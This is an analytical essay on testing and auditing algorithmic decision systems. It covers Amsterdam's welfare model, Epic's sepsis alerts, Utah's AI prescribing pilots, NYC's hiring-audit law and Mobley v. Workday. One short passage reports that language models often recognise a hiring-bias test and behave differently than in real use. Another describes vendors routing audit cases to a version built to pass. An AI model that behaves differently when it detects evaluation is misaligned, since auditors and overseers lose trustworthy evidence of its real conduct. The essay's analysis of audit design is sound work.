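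Reweighting can narrow one gap between groups while leaving some people worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which one group sometimes had a medical condition more often than the other. When the group with the higher rate was a minority, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In welfare checks, a missed case spares the applicant an investigation, so the applicants who lose out are those wrongly flagged. After Amsterdam corrected its model, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals almost equally often, but the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

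Internal tests also put the model's accuracy 20% above the caseworkers'. In 2023 the city began a live pilot, in which a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran for several months in spring and summer (accounts differ on the dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) concludes that the model passed its test phase after some adjustment and then failed in the real world.

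### The city's evaluation, and two readings of it

The official evaluation was more favourable, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. It found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reported drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account. If the model flagged more applications and was right about as often, false positives must have risen. The journalists' account is better supported, because it rests on counts that the city computed for them, while the platform's summary gives no figures. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

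The accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. MIT Technology Review reported that a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register entry says that staff checked applications after the model had flagged them, which is a safeguard for applicants but not an independent comparison.

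The finding that the bias analysis was inconclusive is plausible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The z-score for that gap is only 1.4, so chance could easily have produced it. To detect a gap this size 80% of the time, the analysis would need about 6,400 applications in total, which would take roughly another year at the pilot's pace.

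Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about that much more time to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 for that reason, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

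The project's supporters thought the pilot had succeeded because it exposed a fault before it could affect many people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping the project returned applicants to caseworkers with biases of their own. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, thought the project was a bad idea however well the city tested it. Before the pilot, he had warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect combinations of groups, such as migrant women. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had raised an objection in 2022 that no test result could answer, which was that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify using so much personal data.

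The city's record with testing is mixed. The silent run found a serious bias in 2022 without harming any applicant, so bias can be found without live use. But the city also relied on a test to conclude that it had fixed the problem, and a gap then appeared in the other direction.

### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis system that set off extra alerts early in the pandemic came from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records. Epic reported that the first version had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune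 the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would change how many alerts a hospital gets but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Tuttle and colleagues give a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of that version, and the lowest result was slightly worse than guessing. It came from a later Michigan study that counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness. Some of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered.

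Epic has since replaced the model. Version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere, while version 2, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own patients and uses a standard international definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, far better than Michigan's result for version 1, but performance varied a lot between institutions and most alerts were still false. The study recommends that every hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts.

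### A test that did predict results in use

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease is a more encouraging case. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a test on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 97% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 96% of the others. In 2022 the researchers reported that when nine Thai clinics used it on arriving patients, it caught 91% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95% of the rest. The two studies counted different stages of the disease, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the first test roughly predicted how the software would perform in the clinics.

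The test on stored photographs had predicted the software's accuracy, but not how many patients would leave without a result. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use the software in Thai clinics and found in 2020 that it rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to read, partly because of dim or uneven lighting. Some patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist instead.

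### Why results fail to carry over

The Thai test had the advantage of using photographs from the same screening programme as the later patients. Tests are less reliable when the population changes. The pymetrics models, for example, passed on a reference group and then produced gaps among real applicants. In medicine, the review *Transforming sepsis management* lists differences in patients, treatment habits and data quality among the reasons a model that is accurate in research may perform less well in another hospital.

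Smart Check learned from people whom the city had already investigated, more than half of whom deserved it. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A change like this alters what a score means, which can make the threshold wrong even if the model ranks people as well as before. The correction uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

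real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a true case in use / odds of a true case in training)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27. If half the training cases and 7% of the live ones deserve investigation, the real odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This assumes that the caseworkers' 7% was about right, and that people who deserved investigation looked the same in both sets of records. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low. It considered this easy to fix and the reversal of the bias much harder to explain. The reversal could be due to chance, or the correction may have suited the earlier mix of applicants and been too strong when the mix changed.

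People also respond to the software. Applicants may learn which words raise a score and add them to their résumés. Staff may accept whatever the model recommends, a danger Amsterdam tried to reduce with training and written instructions. Even a helpful response can distort the results. Suppose 100 sepsis alerts include 15 patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent it in five of them. The records then show 10 correct alerts instead of 15, so the model appears to get worse because doctors acted on its alerts.

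The outcome label may also be only a proxy for what matters, as with a supervisor's rating. The city acknowledged that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so a model that predicted this label well could still be poor at finding incorrect applications.

Testing a language model with bare prompts can miss gaps between groups that appear in a realistic hiring context. The model may also recognise the test and then behave differently in real use. Models usually recognised the test when asked to rank one profile under four names.

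### Silent running and pilots

In silent running, the new system scores live cases while the old process makes the decisions. This removes most of the doubt about whether the test cases represent those the system would face in use. It works best if someone also checks cases that the new system did not flag. For example, a city could run a model alongside its caseworkers on 2,000 applications and have investigators examine the results without knowing which applications the model or the caseworkers had flagged.

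| Flagged by | Applications | Investigated | Deserved investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| Only the model | 60 | 60 | 27 |
| Only the caseworkers | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Neither | 1,800 | 200 chosen at random | 4 |

The model was right in 75 of 140 cases (54%) and the caseworkers in 63 (45%). The difference comes entirely from the cases that only one of them flagged, of which the model got 27 right and the caseworkers 15. McNemar's test gives 2.9, below the 3.84 needed for significance, so the city should keep the silent run going. The last row suggests that both missed about 36 applications that deserved investigation, though the true number could be from about 10 to 90.

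Silent running can't show how staff or applicants will react, because nobody acts on the scores. To learn that, the organisation needs a pilot with real decisions. It can keep the comparison fair by assigning cases at random to the new process or the old one. If Amsterdam had left half of its pilot applications with caseworkers, it could have compared the two processes under the same conditions, although each half would have contained only about 800 applications.

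A pilot also needs an achievable pass mark. Data can show that a gap is smaller than some limit, but no amount of it can prove that a model has no bias. Even if a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 10% of women, a city would need about 7,000 applications to have an 80% chance of showing that the women's rate is less than 2 percentage points above the men's. An organisation that can't collect that many has to accept a wider limit or more uncertainty, and it should decide which before it sees the results.

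### Staged release in Utah

A staged release starts with close supervision and relaxes it as evidence builds up. Earlier in 2026, Utah began letting software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing a treatment plan.

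Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases the first did not approve, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The 97% is generous because the second review could raise this figure but not lower it. The sample was also small.

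In October 2026 Utah allowed software from another company, Nolla Health, to issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

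Suppose doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, not even ones they corrected before the patient received them. By the rule of three, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. There could still be up to 300 serious errors among 10,000 later patients. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.6%, or 60 errors. The table shows how often software with a given error rate would get through each stage without a serious error.

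| True rate of serious errors | No errors in the first 100 | No errors in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first stage is therefore good at catching software that is often wrong, but more than a third of the time it would pass software that harms one patient in 100. If doctors notice only four in five serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate after 100 cases with no errors noticed rises from 3% to 3.7%. The first stage is far weaker at detecting errors that affect small groups. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the software treats all five correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 45%.

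The weekly sample has to catch whatever the first two stages missed. If the software treats 300 patients a week and makes a serious error with 1% of them, doctors who check 20 patients a week will take five or six weeks on average to find one. By then the software will have made about 16 serious errors.

Once a state has accepted a tool, the vendor may also be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised this concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to TechTarget. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the software to repeat the first stage after any major update, since 500 clean decisions by the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

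## Who carries out the tests, and whether the duty is enforced

People who agree on which tests to run often disagree about whom to trust to run them. A rule that software must be retested after a major update works only if someone outside the vendor can tell that the update has happened.

Some favour having the tested company pay for its own audit, as it does for its accounts. The auditor gets data and cooperation under a contract, and taxpayers don't have to fund a staff of statisticians. Others would give researchers, journalists and advocacy groups a legal right to the data, because these groups don't need the company's repeat business. Today such outsiders usually need permission. Pymetrics let Bommasani and colleagues analyse its records, and Amsterdam agreed to run the journalists' tests, but another company or city could have refused. Supporters of state supervision argue that only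 a public authority can make an unwilling company hand over its records.

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where large polluters have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported on a two-year experiment in which some factories kept hiring their own auditors and others were assigned one at random. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and the researchers spot-checked their readings. Auditors hired the usual way often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked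 all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. New York's independence rules still let the company choose its auditor.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Cen and Alur point out that the New York rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the system and what evidence to collect. These choices limit what an audit can find.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
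|---|---|---|
| Outputs, either logged decisions or answers to test cases | Selection rates, and decisions that flip in matched pairs | Records missing from the log, and the cause of a gap |
| The model and its training data | Which features cause a gap, and whether another version would work as well | How staff use the score, and whether this version is the one in use |
| Internal records, such as change logs, emails and earlier tests | Which version ran when, what the company knew, and what it did about it | Anything that nobody wrote down |

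In the case of the warehouse system that rewards a forklift certificate, an auditor who sees only the outputs could find that women's impact ratio is 0.67. An auditor with the model and data could trace the gap to the certificate and test a version without it. Only from internal records could an auditor learn that the vendor had already built that version, found that it worked nearly as well, and chosen not to use it.

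Test cases can also mislead if a system handles them differently from real ones. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. A vendor could likewise send an auditor's test cases to a version of its model built to pass the audit. An auditor who has the decision logs can guard against this by resubmitting real applications and checking that the scores match those in the logs.

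Few auditors in New York examine more than a tool's outputs. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to Local Law 144, neither employers nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the vendor's model and training data. The Barcelona agency was in the same position with its search platform.

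### Choosing the scope, the data and the date

A company can get a good audit result without falsifying anything. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the best figures.

Whether Local Law 144 applies to an employer depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's score, so two firms with the same software can have different duties. An outsider can't see how much weight either firm gives the score.

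The employer can also choose which records are audited. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an employer limit them to one region or period if the summary explains why. Suppose a tool's underlying selection rates are 50% for men and 38% for women, a ratio of 0.76, and 150 men and 50 women apply each quarter. An audit of the whole year would, by chance, show a ratio of 0.8 or more about 30% of the time. An audit of a single quarter would do so about 40% of the time. An employer that looked at all four quarters and submitted the best one would have an 87% chance of a ratio of 0.8 or more.

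The department's guidance doesn't require a new audit when the vendor updates the model partway through the year. An employer has to publish only its most recent audit, so an employer that disliked a result could commission another audit. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures unless someone had saved a copy.

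### What investigators found in New York

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they checked the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

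| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It may have emailed its notices to applicants, or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had missed. One firm used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many others should.

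The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers may be publishing only favourable results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began. There are also more innocent explanations. Auditors left out about 20% of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data, and ratios for small groups vary most. Many audits also combine records from different jobs, which can hide low ratios in individual positions, as the pymetrics data showed.

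The law gives employers a reason to hide a bad result. Suppose an audit shows a ratio of 0.7, and the employer's lawyers think publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by two percentage points. Publishing then costs $100,000 on average. The maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the employer expects a 5% chance of getting caught, hiding the audit for a year costs about $27,000 on average. Publishing is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 18%.

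A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. After hundreds of hours of work, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law. The researchers also found that many of the audited tools could have impact ratios below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

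### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The city's department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by a firm that advises employers on such audits. The potential violations concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

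The 17 are only potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. The comparison shows that the city's checks were weak, but it doesn't show how many employers ignored the law altogether, because all 32 companies had published something.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had received few. The low number is poor evidence of compliance, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to DLA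 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department defended its reliance on complaints by citing a lack of resources. Mayuga had told the Council that her department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money for the task.

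The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

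The department has since gained more staff and a new head, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in January 2026. By May the department had authority to employ 561 people, its highest number ever, though only 409 were in post. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, listed cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. There may still have been some, since a budget speech needn't mention every case. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect tougher enforcement. It cited a new research and analytics division and Levine's interest in algorithmic decisions, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

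A New York City Council bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would go further by creating an office of artificial intelligence oversight inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The bill went to committee in May. A separate Council law, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit duty unchanged.

### Duties in Europe, Colorado and California

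Newer laws elsewhere mostly don't copy New York's independent audit.

| Law | Applies from | Does it require a bias test? | Main other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yes, each year, by an independent auditor | Public summary, notice to applicants |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes, but usually by the vendor, with no set measure | Monitoring after release, incident reports, human oversight |
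| Colorado's replacement law | 1 January 2027 | No | Notice, explanation of a refusal, correction of data, human review |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | No | Notice, access to information, an opt-out or appeal, a risk assessment |
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | No, but a test can count as evidence | Keeping records for four years |

The EU's AI Act puts most of the work on the vendor. Software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or decides on public benefits generally counts as high-risk. Before selling it, the vendor must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For these uses the vendor normally certifies its own compliance. After release, it must collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. The deployer must also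 monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Public authorities then check the vendor's claims, with far more access than a New York auditor gets. They can demand the documentation and training data, and can ask for the source code if other checks are not enough. If a vendor considers a system in one of these fields exempt, it must register the system and record its reasons. New York has no similar requirement, so a missing audit there is hard to interpret.

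These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The original Act let only vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The amendment that postponed the duties also extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of system, if the use is strictly necessary and the organisation protects the data. Without such data, a lender can't measure the gap between ethnic groups.

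Colorado's 2024 law would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and deployers to run a risk-management programme and carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it before it took effect with a version that drops all three duties. Under the new version, when a system contributes to a rejection, the person gets an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and a review by a human being. These rights would help the borrower whose bank sent monthly income in the wrong field, but they would do little for a woman who loses out to a pattern that shows up only across thousands of applications, because her own file contains no error.

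California's privacy rules also rely on the individual. They cover tools that replace or substantially replace human judgement, whereas an earlier draft also included tools that played a key part in a person's decision. As in New York, an employer can avoid the rules by giving a recruiter real authority over the result. The rules do give employers an indirect reason to test. An employer needn't offer applicants an opt-out if its tool is used only to assess their ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It would struggle to show this without testing the tool. The state's civil rights rules also encourage testing indirectly, because a court may consider whether an employer tested its software, how well, and what it did about the results.

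### Suing the vendor

A government can also leave testing to the company and hold it liable if its software discriminates. The leading US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

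Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court for northern California, let the case continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who chose to join. This step was preliminary, and Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

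In March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's further argument that the federal age-discrimination law protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from practices with an unjustified disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed with Workday's reading, so the ruling may be overturned on appeal. The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact doesn't address age. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

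A lawsuit has a large advantage over a purchased audit because the court can order the vendor to hand over internal records, including tests it would have preferred to keep private. But lawsuits are slow. Three years after Mobley sued, the parties were still arguing about which claims the law allowed. Most rejected applicants also don't know that software was involved or which vendor supplied it.

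Liability also affects what companies choose to find out. *Null Compliance* describes "deliberate ignorance", in which a firm avoids measuring a gap because the measurement could be used against it. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers examine their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. California partly counters this by letting employers cite good testing in their defence and requiring them to keep the underlying records.

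### Cost and uncertainty

Employers and vendors object that testing duties are expensive and that nobody can say exactly what they require. The objection is strongest for small employers. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. A firm with 200 applicants a year would pay $100 per applicant, and an audit of so few people can easily miss a real gap. A platform with 20,000 applicants would pay $1 per applicant and get a much more reliable result.

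New York's law doesn't specify whether the daily penalty applies per tool, per applicant or per job posting, and no federal agency has promised employers that it won't hold a bad published result against them. When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law, he said he had reservations about the burden it would place on companies developing the technology.

Supporters of regulation reply that untested software also does harm. Burrows, in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that tools nobody can show to predict performance "screen out capable people quietly and at scale", and that this hurts employers too.

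Much of the argument about cost is about who should pay. New York put the duty on employers because it has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national government can put the duty on vendors, as the EU has. A vendor can then spread the expense over all its clients and use their combined records to examine each type of job.

Clearer rules would resolve much of the uncertainty employers complain about, but employers that would rather not publish an audit also benefit from vague rules. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. A city could also require every employer using such software to file either an audit or a signed statement of why the law doesn't apply. If an employer filed no audit, investigators could then check its stated reason, whereas now they can see only that no audit has been posted.
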